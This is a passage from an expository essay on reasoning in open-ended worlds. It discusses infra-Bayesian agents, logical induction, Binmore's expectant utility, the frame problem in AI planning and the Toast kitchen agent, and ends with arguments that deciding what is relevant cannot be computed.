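| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided disaster without needing the right prior, but in mostly safe worlds it lost about a hundred times as much as the Bayesian. It also gained nothing over a Bayesian with an accurate prior. The reported regrets work out to 9.6 for each pull of the trapped lever in a risky world and 0.4 for each pull of the worse lever in a safe one. A Bayesian who knew which lever was which would therefore avoid the trapped lever whenever she thought the chance of a risky world was above 4%. The experiment shows the harm done by a confident and badly mistaken prior, and a Bayesian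 with a vaguer prior would have avoided most of that harm.

In another test, the agent knew only that one lever paid with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and that these probabilities could change at every step. It always chose the second lever, whose worst case is better. The agent doesn't switch even if the first lever pays with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.4 for a thousand rounds. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct, since an adversary could make the first lever look attractive and then lower its payoff. They add that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would choose the same lever.

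Appel and Kosoy have a better answer to the charge of excessive caution. Several hypotheses can be true of the same world, some more detailed than others, and an agent with low regret on all of them earns about as much as the most favourable true one guarantees. Suppose the list also includes the hypothesis that the first lever always pays with probability 0.7. The agent can try that lever and keep pulling it as long as about seven pulls in ten pay. If an adversary lowers the payoff, the average soon falls and the agent returns to the second lever, having lost little. The agent is therefore cautious only about features of the world that no true hypothesis on its list describes.

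This makes the choice of hypotheses very important. The hypothesis that anything can happen is true of every world, but it guarantees nothing. Savage's cook put the chance of a rotten egg at 1/10 and had not considered salmonella, which he would value at −100. If he leaves the chance of salmonella completely open, the worst case of eating any egg is so bad that he throws them all away. To justify breaking the egg into the bowl, he needs a hypothesis that limits the chance of salmonella to about 2.6%. He can now supply a bound instead of a probability, but he can't supply one for a danger he has never thought of.

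Infra-Bayesianism therefore weakens realizability without removing it. The agent's list must still contain a true hypothesis, but that hypothesis can be incomplete. Appel and Kosoy think this is much more realistic, and give the example of a household robot that can predict its own movements and the behaviour of objects quite well, but can only narrow down what people will do. Nobody has yet shown that hypotheses about an ordinary kitchen or street can be general enough to be true, specific enough to be useful and simple enough for a machine to handle.

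The guarantees have improved. Appel and Kosoy prove that, for several classes of hypotheses, regret over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the average regret per round roughly halves when the number of rounds quadruples. They measure regret against the best result an agent could guarantee in the worst case. The more usual benchmark is the action that turns out best in hindsight, but in some of these settings no agent can be guaranteed to come close to it. Their results also assume that the same actions and the same limits apply in every round, so an agent can experiment without losing later options. The results therefore don't cover a robot that might break something irreplaceable.

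Their method does not run efficiently, but Kosoy and Pathak found a special case that does. Each of their hypotheses is a set of linear equations that connect the agent's action to the average outcome. For example, a hypothesis about a garden might specify the total yield of two beds for each amount of water, but not how much each bed produces. The simplest version of their learner repeats one action for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the region the learner currently treats as possible, the learner enlarges that region. It then picks the action with the best worst case within the region. If one bed always happens to produce twice as much as the other, the learner may never find out whether this has to be so. It doesn't need to, because it loses nothing by ignoring outcomes that never occur.

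Kosoy and Pathak's learner runs in a practical amount of time, and its regret also grows roughly as √T. But they prove that several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for any of them would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. Allowing incomplete hypotheses therefore frees the agent from needing a full description of the world, but the demand for computation remains.

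### Prices for unproved sentences

An agent can have a complete description of the world and still be unable to work out what follows from it. Leaving part of the world undescribed doesn't help with this problem. Suppose someone offers Emmy a bet that a certain digit of π is a 7, and the digit is too far along for her to compute in time. A probability of 1/10 seems sensible. But the laws of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1 and every contradiction a probability of 0. Since the digit follows from the definition of π, these laws require her probability to be 1 or 0 already. This kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty.

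*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) treats an agent's probabilities as prices in a market. Each sentence of a formal language has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 50 cents on a given day means that the agent assigns the sentence a probability of 50% that day and will buy or sell shares at that price. Meanwhile, a separate process slowly proves theorems. The traders are procedures that decide what to buy and sell and run in polynomial time, a common standard for efficient computation. The agent is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

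The limit on risk matters because a trader with unlimited credit could double its stake after every loss until it won. But even a trader with limited credit can exploit inconsistent prices. If a sentence and its negation are both priced at 60 cents, a trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 and will never owe more than $1. If this continues day after day, the trader's profits grow without limit. The criterion rules this out, so a logical inductor's prices for a sentence and its negation must converge to a total of $1.

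The same reasoning covers the digits of π. Suppose a market keeps charging 20 cents for shares in sentences saying that some distant digit is a 7, and a tenth of these digits really are 7s. A trader can sell a share, wait for someone to compute the digit, and then sell another. It makes 10 cents a share on average, and can limit its losses by staking only a small part of its money each time. To prevent this, the market has to move its price toward 10 cents, unless some efficient procedure can tell which of the digits are 7s. The agent arrives at Emmy's sensible 1/10 because it would lose money at any other lasting price.

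A simpler market might pay out on a sentence only when someone proves it. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains why Garrabrant and colleagues did not use one. Some sentences can be neither proved nor refuted, and in the simpler market, shares in such a sentence or its negation would never pay, so they would be worth nothing. The paper describes their alternative, which values a trader's shares in every assignment of truth and falsehood that is consistent, at the level of simple logical connectives, with what the agent has proved so far. In each assignment, either the sentence or its negation is true, so one share in the sentence plus one in its negation is always worth $1.

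*Logical Induction* (2016), the longer paper by Garrabrant and colleagues, proves that a computer program can meet the criterion. Any single trader will decline to trade at some set of prices. The program combines the traders into one "supertrader", includes more of them each day, and sets prices at which the supertrader doesn't trade. Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties they had wanted in a reasoner with limited time from the criterion alone. A logical inductor learns to assign high probabilities to theorems before the slower process proves them. It also learns from patterns in its observations and comes to trust its own future judgments.

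These guarantees hold only in the limit. One could set the prices for the first million days at random and still have a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a finite profit in a million days. Emmy may need an answer on day three. Infra-Bayesian regret bounds are more useful here because they apply to a stated number of rounds.

A logical inductor also supplies beliefs without a rule for acting on them, and its beliefs about actions can stay wrong. Suppose traders bet on how much Emmy would get if she took the $10, and their stakes are returned if she doesn't take it. If she expects to get nothing by taking the $10 and never takes it, every stake is returned, so no trader can profit from her mistake and nothing corrects it. AIXI had the same problem with the green button, which it never pressed.

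Infra-Bayesianism grew partly out of this work. Diffractor describes a more general form of logical induction built on incomplete hypotheses, such as the one that covers only every second bit. If one of these hypotheses is true, the predictions agree with it in the limit, even when no computer could predict the whole sequence. Infra-Bayesianism added actions and a rule for choosing them.

### An anthropologist from Mars

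Binmore agrees that large worlds contain events with no ordinary probability, but he rejects the pessimism of the maximin rule. Binmore (2015), in *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory*, imagines a blind anthropologist from Mars at a roulette table where people bet only on low numbers (1 to 18) or high ones (19 to 36). After listening for a while, she gives each range a probability of 1/2. Then a new player starts betting on odd or even. She had ignored this distinction and has no probability for either outcome.

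Binmore gives such an event a lower and an upper probability, based only on events for which she already has one. The lower probability of E is that of the largest such event that lies wholly inside E, and the upper probability is that of the smallest that contains E. For "odd" they are 0 and 1. For "odd and low" they are 0 and 1/2. He then combines them by a rule from the economist Leonid Hurwicz:

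π(E) = (1 − α) · lower + α · upper

α is near 0 for a pessimist and near 1 for an optimist. In Ellsberg's urn, black has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3, so π(black) = 2α/3. Whenever α is below 1/2, this is less than the 1/3 for red, and the agent also prefers bet D to bet C. Setting α to 0 gives the maximin rule.

Binmore argues that only α = 1/2 is rational. Suppose you toss one fair coin if the roulette number is odd and a different fair coin if it is even, and win if the coin you toss lands heads. He thinks this bet should be worth as much as a bet on a single coin. But in his method, you are sure to win only if both coins would have landed heads, and sure to lose only if both would have landed tails, each with probability 1/4. The lower and upper probabilities of winning are therefore 1/4 and 3/4, and the rule gives 1/2 only if α is 1/2.

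This is a good argument against pessimism for someone who uses Binmore's upper and lower probabilities, but it does not affect infra-Bayesians. Their credal set for the roulette table can contain every possible probability of an odd number, with the coins fair and independent of the wheel in each case. The chance of winning is then 1/2 under every distribution in the set, so the worst case is also 1/2.

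The Martian's new numbers can also behave strangely. At α = 1/2, each of the four combinations, such as "odd and low", gets 1/4, and they add up to 1. But if she distinguishes all 36 numbers instead, each single number also has a lower probability of 0 and an upper one of 1/2, so each gets 1/4 and together they add up to 9. She would pay as much for a ticket on the number 7 as for one on all nine odd low numbers. Binmore knows that these numbers are not probabilities in general, and so he needs a new formula for the value of a bet. For one that gives a utility of x if E happens and y if it doesn't, both on a scale from 0 to 1, it is

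u = xy + x(1 − y) · π(E) + y(1 − x) · π(not E)

This equals ordinary expected utility when π(E) and π(not E) add up to 1, as they always do at α = 1/2. With three or more events, the results can differ.

Binmore calls the result "expectant utility" because he means it as a temporary measure until the Martian has heard enough spins to form real probabilities. It fills a gap left by reverse Bayesianism, which would keep low and high at 1/2 each but would not divide them further. Binmore also objects to theories that let beliefs depend on desires. His example is Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The infra-Bayesian update seems open to the same objection, because it keeps a record of rewards the agent might have had. Kosoy and Appel could reply that the agent needs this record to stick to its best plan.

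### The moth again

The conservationist deciding whether to release a moth had not thought that it might eat native plants. Expectant utility would help her once she had noticed this possibility and wanted to give it a provisional number, but it can't be applied to a possibility she hasn't noticed. Binmore's Martian, too, hears the new player bet on odd before doing any calculation.

An infra-Bayesian conservationist could do more. She could hold the hypothesis that the moth eats prickly pear and leave its effect on everything else open. This would protect her from a danger she had never described in detail, but only if someone had included the state of the native plants in her observations and made her rewards depend on it. She would also never have released the moth, because in the worst case it destroys all the native plants. The real moth did them no harm, but to release it she would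 have needed a hypothesis that limited the damage, and so some knowledge of what the moth eats.

Logical induction doesn't require her to have a complete description of Australia or to see everything that follows from one. If her formal language has words for moths and native plants, it contains the sentence "the moth eats native plants", and the market will eventually put a price on it. But the market will also price infinitely many other sentences about the moth, such as ones about its weight on a given day or the number of spots on its wings, and the logical induction criterion gives her no way to tell which prices to check before she opens the cage.

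## A kitchen agent and the frame problem

AI researchers ran into a simpler form of the conservationist's difficulty in the 1960s, when they tried to describe actions in logic so that a computer could work out their consequences. They could easily write down what an action changes, but had trouble specifying everything it leaves unchanged.

### Writing down what stays the same

Suppose a kitchen robot has two rules: washing a pan makes it clean, and moving a pan puts it in a new place. If the robot washes a pan and moves it to the shelf, it can't conclude that the pan is still clean, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving a pan makes it dirty. The programmer has to add that moving a pan doesn't affect whether it is clean, and that washing it doesn't affect where it is. Logicians call such additions frame axioms. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified the problem in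 1969, while trying to prove that a man could start a conversation by looking up a phone number and dialling it. They had to add that he still has a telephone after looking up the number.

Most actions don't affect most facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that describing a world with M actions and N changeable facts therefore takes almost M × N frame axioms, which state what each action leaves unchanged. With 20 actions and 50 facts, that is up to 1,000 axioms, and each new action can add 50 more.

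One remedy is a general rule that facts stay as they are unless there is evidence that an action changed them. Classical logic can't express this rule, because new information never removes a conclusion in it. The rule needs conclusions that can be removed. We normally conclude that a chair will keep its colour when someone moves it, but we must withdraw that conclusion if we learn that they moved it into a vat of paint. Researchers developed logics that allow this, but simple versions gave strange results. In the "Yale shooting problem", someone loads a gun, waits and then shoots a man. The rule permits the obvious story, in which the gun stays loaded and the man dies. It also permits a story in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the man lives. In each story, one fact changes after the gun is loaded, so the rule doesn't favour either.

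A neater solution, called a successor state axiom, combines everything that can happen to a fact into one rule. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, gives its general form, which in words is:

F is true after an action if and only if the action makes F true, or F was already true and the action does not make it false.

For example, the pan is clean after an action if and only if the action was washing it, or the pan was already clean and the action was not cooking in it. This rule covers all 20 actions. Reaching for the salt is neither washing the pan nor cooking in it, so the pan stays as it was. With one such rule per fact, 50 facts need 50 rules and no frame axioms.

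Thielscher applies the method to a murder case. A nephew pours milk into his aunt's tea, and she drinks it and dies of poisoning, although he had no chance to poison the tea beforehand. To show that poisoned milk would explain her death, a program has to infer that she was still alive after he poured it. The rule for "alive" gives this result because pouring milk isn't drinking poison.

The program still has to apply a rule to every fact for every action, so tracking 50 facts through ten actions takes 500 applications. Thielscher distinguishes this computing effort from the effort of writing the rules. One can reduce the computing by writing one rule per action and applying it to a complete list of what is true, but then the program needs that list at the start. His own system avoids this by treating the state of the world as a single expression, which can include a variable for whatever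 else is true. According to the Encyclopedia, researchers have now more or less solved the frame problem in this narrow, logical sense.

The solution applies to listed actions and facts. Thielscher assumes a fixed, finite set of relevant actions, and Brachman and Levesque (2005) mention, as one limit of a basic version of the logic, that it leaves out unnamed events. If a dog licks the pan and nobody has listed this action, the robot's rule still implies that the pan is clean.

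The programmer also has to choose a sensible list of facts, because "most things stay the same" is true only for such a list. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so switching off the fridge changes a fact about every particle in the universe. Logicians can easily write a rule for fridgeons, but the logic doesn't determine which facts belong on the list.

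### A robot, a battery and a bomb

In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Dennett uses "frame problem" more broadly. He imagines a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out to save the battery. It knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but has not worked out that the bomb will come along. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. They teach a third robot to ignore irrelevant consequences, but it is still listing the thousands it should ignore when its bomb explodes.

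A rule that things on a wagon move with it would have saved the first robot. If the second had known only 50 facts, it could have checked them all in time. The difficulty grows when a robot knows as much as a person. Dennett describes getting a turkey sandwich and a beer at midnight. He knows that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives and that a slice of bread is smaller than Mount Everest, along with trillions of other facts, and he considers almost none of them. Yet if someone had told him the turkey was poisoned, he would have acted differently. He is somehow sensitive to all sorts of information without going through it item by item.

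Computing power is part of the problem, since a fast enough robot could finish its deductions before the bomb exploded. Programmers also save time with a "sleeping dog" strategy, in which the robot updates only the facts that its action obviously changes. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard would update the location of the cup and the contents of the cupboard. If there was a spoon in the cup, the robot now has a false belief about where the spoon is. A rule about things inside cups would correct this, but what else matters depends on the task. A robot making tea needs to register that it can now fill the cup, while a robot cleaning the cupboard needs to register that it can now reach the shelf under the cup.

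An agent that can retrieve information quickly still has to work out what to retrieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a search engine can find every page containing both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second, but someone first has to realise that bananas and mandolins are relevant to the problem.

Loui (1989), in *Defeasible Decisions*, objects to calling any of this the frame problem. He separates the problem of "turning stones", which is how to know what to leave unexamined without examining it, from "Hamlet's problem", which is when to stop thinking. He answers both by treating each calculation as an argument that a fuller one may defeat. Suppose he is thinking of renting an Alfa Romeo, and there is a 40% chance that his department will pay. He values the rental at 10 if the department pays and −1 if it doesn't, so the expected utility is 3.4, compared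 with 2 for an economy car. Then he considers how his department chairman would react. This lowers the values to 8 and −4 and the expected utility to 0.8, so he should take the economy car.

Loui's agent acts on the best argument it has when time runs out. It may stop too early, but it doesn't need another calculation to decide when to stop. Programmers can compare ways of searching for arguments beforehand and install a good one. This is a sensible answer to Hamlet's problem if the stopping point doesn't have to be optimal. It is a less satisfying answer to the problem of the stones, because the choice of car changed only once the chairman came to mind, and nothing in the first calculation pointed to him.

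### Dreyfus and the regress of frames

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had criticised AI research since the 1960s. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, recalls that Marvin Minsky, the head of MIT's AI laboratory, expected a few million facts about objects and their uses to give a computer common sense. Dreyfus thought the real difficulty was knowing which of these facts were relevant in a given situation. Minsky proposed organising them into "frames", descriptions of typical situations such as a birthday party, each with the facts that normally matter there. (Minsky's frames are not the same thing as frame axioms.)

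A program has to recognise that it is at a birthday party before it can use the birthday frame. A cake and balloons might also be in a shop window. If the program needs another frame to tell it which features distinguish a party from a shop, it needs yet another to know when to use that one. Dreyfus concluded that any program based on frames would face this regress. He thought researchers had avoided it by building "micro-worlds", in which they decided beforehand which few features could be relevant.

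The regress depends on the premise that a program can recognise a situation only by consulting another frame, so it would end if some recognition worked differently. Defenders of classical AI reply that people overlook consequences too, so a robot could simply limit what it considers. Fodor answered that somebody still has to decide where to set the limit. The regress argument is therefore strong against frames as a complete account of relevance, but it doesn't rule out every mechanism, so the claim that no computation could determine relevance needs a separate argument.

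Dreyfus himself thought that some mechanism determines what is relevant in a situation. *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008) summarises Dreyfus's view that the frame problem arises partly from assuming that representations guide intelligent behaviour. In Dreyfus's alternative, a skilled person learns through experience to distinguish situations more and more finely, and each situation calls for a response without her having to look up facts about it. For example, what someone has learned about finding her way around a city becomes part of how its streets look to her.

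### Hard plans and a video game

Some researchers at MIT came to similar conclusions from within AI. One was David Chapman, who later wrote about meta-rationality, the judgement involved in choosing and adapting formal methods. In *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (1987), he studied programs that plan a sequence of actions to achieve several goals at once. Achieving one goal can undo another, as when a cook needs the only pan for both an omelette and a pancake. Chapman wrote a planner called TWEAK and proved that its plans are correct and that it finds a plan whenever one exists.

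TWEAK leaves the order of the steps open for as long as it can, so it has to check whether a fact will hold in every order the plan still allows. Chapman showed that a computer can do this efficiently if each action always has the same effects. But the effects of real actions often depend on the circumstances. For example, carrying a tray to the table also moves a cup, but only if the cup is on the tray. Chapman proved that the check is NP-hard for such actions, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. Trying every order doesn't solve the problem, because even ten unordered steps have 3,628,800 possible orders.

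He also proved that no algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists, because one can describe any computer program as a planning problem. The proof assumes a world of unlimited size. In a kitchen with finitely many objects and states, a planner could in principle search every state, so the results mainly support the claim about how much computation planning takes. They also concern the worst case, and many actual tasks may be much easier.

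Chapman turned away from general planners and worked with Philip Agre on Pengi, a program that plays Pengo, a video game in which the player and its enemies kick deadly blocks of ice at each other. Pengi identifies things by their current role for the player, for example as the block it could kick at the nearest enemy, and doesn't keep a description of every block under a name such as BLOCK-17. Agre called these role-based descriptions "deictic representations". Different blocks can fill the same role at different times, and Pengi treats them all alike. When a block in the right role is close enough, a rule makes the program kick it. The program can look at the screen again instead of deducing what has stayed the same since its last move.

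Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, built robots on a similar principle, using "the world as its own model". Dreyfus welcomed both projects but thought they had sidestepped the frame problem. Brooks's robots respond only to fixed features of their surroundings. Pengi doesn't learn, and its designers decided in advance everything that could be relevant in the game. Dreyfus is right that Pengi's sense of relevance comes from its designers, but his objection leaves open how far a simple agent can get once somebody has chosen the right roles for it, and why such simple choices are ever good enough.

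### A simulated cook

Agre and Horswill, in *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997), study this question with Toast, a program that acts as a short-order cook in a simulated kitchen. Customers order dishes, and at each tick of the clock Toast does the following:

1. It chooses an ingredient that is already being prepared.
2. It looks up the action that takes this ingredient to its next state.
3. If the action needs tools, it chooses some of the right type.
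4. If they are clean, it performs the action. Otherwise it cleans one of them.

In one run, the program Toast had to make an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of toast, and set the table. It beat three eggs and put butter in a pan. While the butter melted, it put bread in the toaster, and while the bread toasted, it put a knife on a plate. When the bread popped up, Toast buttered the slice and went back to the omelette. It got all the information it needed from the current state of the objects around it, and kept no schedule or model of the kitchen.

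Agre and Horswill prove why this can work by starting with the simplest kitchen. They describe a kitchen as a set of states and a set of actions, each of which turns one state into another. A policy assigns an action to every state, and it solves a problem if it eventually reaches a goal. A single egg goes through a chain of states:

fresh → broken → beaten → cooked → burnt

In each state, only one action moves the egg to the next stage, so the agent has nothing to choose. Its policy is to stop if the egg is cooked and otherwise take the next step. This policy succeeds unless the egg is already burnt.

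Tools add very little difficulty. An object counts as a tool if the cook can always return it to a ready state without changing anything else, and if every other action involving it requires it to be ready. A whisk qualifies if the cook can wash it without disturbing the eggs. Agre and Horswill prove that a policy for a kitchen without tools also works in one with tools, as long as the cook cleans each tool when it is needed.

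With many eggs, the cook needs a consistent way to choose one, such as always taking the leftmost egg that isn't finished. A cook who chose without any order might keep starting new eggs and never finish one. The cook can alternate between several dishes in any way and still complete them all, as long as the dishes use separate objects and the cook keeps returning to each one. Three dishes with four steps each allow 34,650 orders, and Toast doesn't have to compare them because they all work. Chapman's planner had to take order into account because its steps could interfere with one another.

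### What the kitchen contributes

These conditions hold in ordinary kitchens partly because people make them hold. Agre and Horswill use the term "lifeworld" for an environment described in terms of the customary ways of acting in it. Cooks put things back, keep supplies in stock and own enough bowls. They do this whether or not they need anything at the moment, which saves them from solving a new problem each time later on. Agre and Horswill compare this to keeping a flashlight in the car, always in the same place and with fresh batteries, so that the driver doesn't have to plan for a nighttime breakdown before every trip.

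Habits can also replace memory. If Toast is cooking one of a dozen identical eggs, it has to find the same egg again after doing something else. In the original version, any egg no longer in its starting state was in use. Later versions kept idle eggs in the refrigerator, so every egg on the counter or in the pan was one to cook. To make two dishes, the cook can use two work areas and turn from one to the other. Agre and Horswill prove that this works too, as long as the cook keeps both turning and cooking.

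The customary places where people put objects can even indicate facts that nobody can see. Hospital staff can't tell by looking whether a tongue depressor is sterile, so they treat one in its paper wrapper as clean and one in the bin as dirty. In a kitchen, whether a fork is in the drawer or the sink indicates whether it is ready to use.

Savage's cook could use a habit in the same way. If he always breaks eggs into a saucer first, a rotten one never reaches the other five, and he doesn't have to estimate how likely a rotten egg is. But a habit like this doesn't always give the best result, because he has to wash the saucer every time. If only one egg in a hundred is rotten, the saucer has an expected utility of 8.97, compared with 9.9 for the bowl.

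### Where the proofs stop

The proofs require that the cook can always do nothing and leave an ingredient as it is. Agre and Horswill note that this "is not a trivial assumption". A pancake in a hot pan, for example, keeps cooking while the cook is busy with something else. The proofs guarantee that each dish gets finished eventually, but not by any deadline. Toast turned its pancakes in time during the run, but the theorem about alternating between dishes doesn't guarantee this.

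A cook can also run out of separate objects, such as bowls and burners. A bowl of batter is unavailable until the cook uses the batter, and a burner is unavailable until the dish is done. With one bowl and one pan, a cook could fill the bowl with batter that needs the pan, while the pan holds butter for an omelette that needs the bowl. The cook couldn't continue either dish without giving up the batter or the butter. Agre and Horswill acknowledge that such deadlocks happen when people cook for more guests than their kitchen can handle, and say the usual solution is to own more equipment. The cook then has less to schedule because somebody anticipated what equipment the kitchen would need.

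Toast also avoids the fate of Dennett's robots, because its designers had already selected the relevant states and actions. It never considers the colour of the walls, because its table doesn't include walls. But it would fail the test Dennett applied to his midnight snack. If someone told Toast that the eggs were poisoned, it would cook them anyway, since an egg in its world can only be fresh, broken, beaten, cooked or burnt.

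Agre and Horswill analyzed the kitchen with formal tools, so Toast is poor evidence that kitchen activity can't be described formally, and they don't present it that way. They use mathematics to explain when an agent can manage without a plan or a complete model. They also deny that anyone could live entirely by simple reactions like Toast's, and argue that the harder thinking people do relies on a largely dependable background. But Toast can't carry out this analysis itself; it depends on structure that Agre and Horswill found by studying the kitchen.

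Shoppers can find the butter in a supermarket they have never visited because supermarkets keep it with the other dairy products. An unfamiliar kitchen may have some of the same structure, since cups are usually in a cupboard. Other conventions are local. One household might keep a bowl of painted eggs on the counter as a decoration, and a version of Toast that treats every egg on the counter as one to cook would break them into a pan. The program's table would be correct for eggs and it would choose its action according to the rules, but the convention linking the table and rules to this kitchen would be false. Toast can't test that convention, and the theorems can't help until somebody notices that one of their conditions has failed.

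Even in a familiar kitchen, someone might use a tool in an unusual way, such as prying open a stuck lid with the handle of a spoon. Toast's spoons are either clean or dirty, and the actions available for them don't include prying. Agre and Horswill say that people often improvise like this when the usual practices fail, but they leave how to model it to future research.

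## The claim that deciding what is relevant cannot be computed

The biologist Stuart Kauffman considers it very important that objects can be used for things they weren't made for, as when someone pries open a lid with a spoon. His example is a screwdriver, which is made to tighten screws but can also open a can of paint, wedge a door, scrape putty off a window or stab someone. Kauffman calls its uses indefinite, meaning that nobody can list them all in advance, because they depend on what people will want to do and what else they have to hand. He doesn't claim that there are infinitely many.

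In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) conclude from such examples that no algorithm can achieve artificial general intelligence, which they take to include setting one's own goals and coping with ill-defined situations. They use "algorithm" to mean any process that a universal Turing machine can run, so their conclusion covers every program on an ordinary computer, including those that control robots.

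Roli and colleagues develop the argument with an engine block. It can drive a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles or a tool for cracking coconuts. You can't deduce one of these uses from another. For example, knowing that the block works as a paperweight tells you that it is heavy, but not that it has sharp corners. A planning program can work out that the block would crack a coconut if it already knows that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. Roli and colleagues say that such a program has discovered nothing new. They compare its world to a box of Lego bricks, which fit together in a huge number of ways, all determined by their shapes. A person with sticky tape and a cutter isn't limited by those shapes.

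A robot could try things out, but cracking the coconut may take several steps, and the early ones may not look like progress. Suppose it has 20 possible moves and needs five particular ones in a row. If it could tell after each move whether it was getting closer, it would need at most 100 tries. If it learns nothing until the coconut cracks, it may have to try 20⁵ = 3.2 million sequences, which takes about a year at ten seconds each. This shows only that blind search is slow. Roli and colleagues argue that the task is impossible because nobody can list the possibilities, and so no algorithm can deal with them.

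### The argument in six steps

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, give a fuller version of the argument. "Relevance realization" is the ability to pick out what matters in a situation before anyone has stated a problem. Simon's heuristics don't explain this ability, because an agent can apply one only after it has a goal, a set of actions and some idea of what kind of situation it is in. The argument then goes as follows:

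1. The features of the world that might be relevant do not form a set that anyone can state beforehand. The world may be endlessly fine-grained, and there may be no end to the valid ways of dividing it into features.
2. Relevant features have no property in common, so no general definition picks them out.
3. Nobody knows in advance how the relevant features of a situation are related, so an agent can't simply infer some of them from others.
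4. Limiting a search to what is relevant is a search problem too. It needs limits of its own, and so on without end.
5. An algorithm works only inside a formal frame that someone has given it. No such frame covers relevance in general, so no algorithm can fully capture relevance realization.
6. Organisms do realize relevance. They must therefore do it by a process that is not an algorithm.

Steps 1 to 4 restate and extend the frame problem. The last two steps turn this difficulty for programmers into a claim about what thinking is. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that agency, cognition and consciousness are not forms of computation. Jaeger has kept to this view. In a 2026 interview on the podcast Brain Inspired (*BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*), he discussed the ability to judge which problem is worth solving as a fundamental difference between living organisms and AI.

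### Goals that come from staying alive

If organisms don't use an algorithm, they need some other way to determine what is relevant. Jaeger and colleagues start from the fact that a living cell makes itself. Its enzymes control the chemical reactions that produce its parts, including more enzymes. Its membrane maintains the internal conditions those reactions need, and the reactions supply the material for the membrane. Biologists call this mutual dependence organizational closure. *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) returns to the concept.

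A cell that stops doing this dies. Jaeger and colleagues therefore say that the cell has its own goal, to keep itself going, and that some things are good or bad for it. They don't mean that the cell is aware of anything. A chess program, by contrast, has the goal of winning only because its programmers chose it, and nothing happens to the program if it loses.

Goals turn some features of the surroundings into affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for opportunities and obstacles. An open door is an opportunity for someone who wants to leave the room. Goals, actions and affordances change one another. For example, someone who wants to paint a door notices that a screwdriver will open the paint can. Once the can is open, she has a new goal, protecting the carpet, and yesterday's newspaper becomes useful. Jaeger and colleagues think evolution works the same way. New abilities create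 new opportunities, so the space of possibilities grows along with the organisms, and nobody could have specified it at the start.

They accept that a computer can simulate parts of this process, and that such simulations have had impressive empirical success, but they deny that any simulation could capture all of it. Roli and colleagues make the same concession, and add that algorithms remain a good way to study many aspects of organisms.

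Other critics share this diagnosis but do not tie it to living things. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) object that Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence takes the agent's goals as given. They say that general intelligence begins earlier, with the formation of problems, which they attribute to self-organization in networks of interacting elements. They extend this idea to agents and systems in general.

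### Relevance relative to a goal

Step 2 is true if it means that no feature is relevant in every situation. Jaeger and colleagues compare relevance to biological fitness, since no trait makes an animal fit in every environment. But biologists can ask which of two animals is fitter in a particular environment. A procedure for deciding what is relevant could likewise take the situation and the goal as inputs.

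Decision theory has a procedure for deciding what is relevant. A feature is relevant if learning about it could change which act is best. In the boat example, hiring the surveyor raises the sailor's expected utility from 110 to 133, because she can stay at home if the boat fails the survey. The survey is therefore worth 23 units to her. If the colour of the hull has no bearing on any outcome, learning it is worth nothing. The same test works in the egg and cactus moth examples, although the relevant features have nothing else in common.

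Jaeger and colleagues similarly describe relevance as a function of an organism's goals and of how the situation helps or hinders them. But the test requires a decision table, and if storms aren't in the table, the sailor can't learn from the test to consider storm damage. Step 2 therefore rules out a fixed list of relevant features, but not a procedure that evaluates candidate features. It is harder to explain where those candidates come from.

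### Cannot be listed, cannot be computed

A program can deal with a set of things without listing them all. Nobody can write out all the whole numbers, but a program can tell whether any given one is even. Some sets can't be listed in full even by a program that runs forever. For example, no program can list exactly the programs that never stop. But a simple program can print an endless series of them, such as one that counts upwards from 1, one that counts upwards from 2, and so on. It misses some members of the set but finds as many as anyone wants. The robot with the coconut needs only one use of the engine block that works, so even a proof that no program could list all the block's uses would not show that no program could find a working one.

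Programs can also find unlisted uses for objects by reasoning from physical properties. Suppose a kitchen robot's program includes the law of the lever and the facts that a spoon is stiff and 15 cm long. If the robot puts one end of the spoon under a jar's lid and rests the spoon on the rim 1 cm from that end, pushing on the other end applies 14 times as much force to the lid. The robot can therefore infer that the spoon will pry off the lid, even if nobody has listed prying as a use of spoons.

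Roli and colleagues would reply that this use was already implicit in the robot's description of the world, and that every description leaves something out. If the robot has no variable for electrical conductivity, it can't deduce that a spoon is dangerous inside a toaster. This is a good argument for the missing-input claim, but the impossibility claim also requires showing that no program could add the missing variable after observing what happens when the spoon is put in the toaster.

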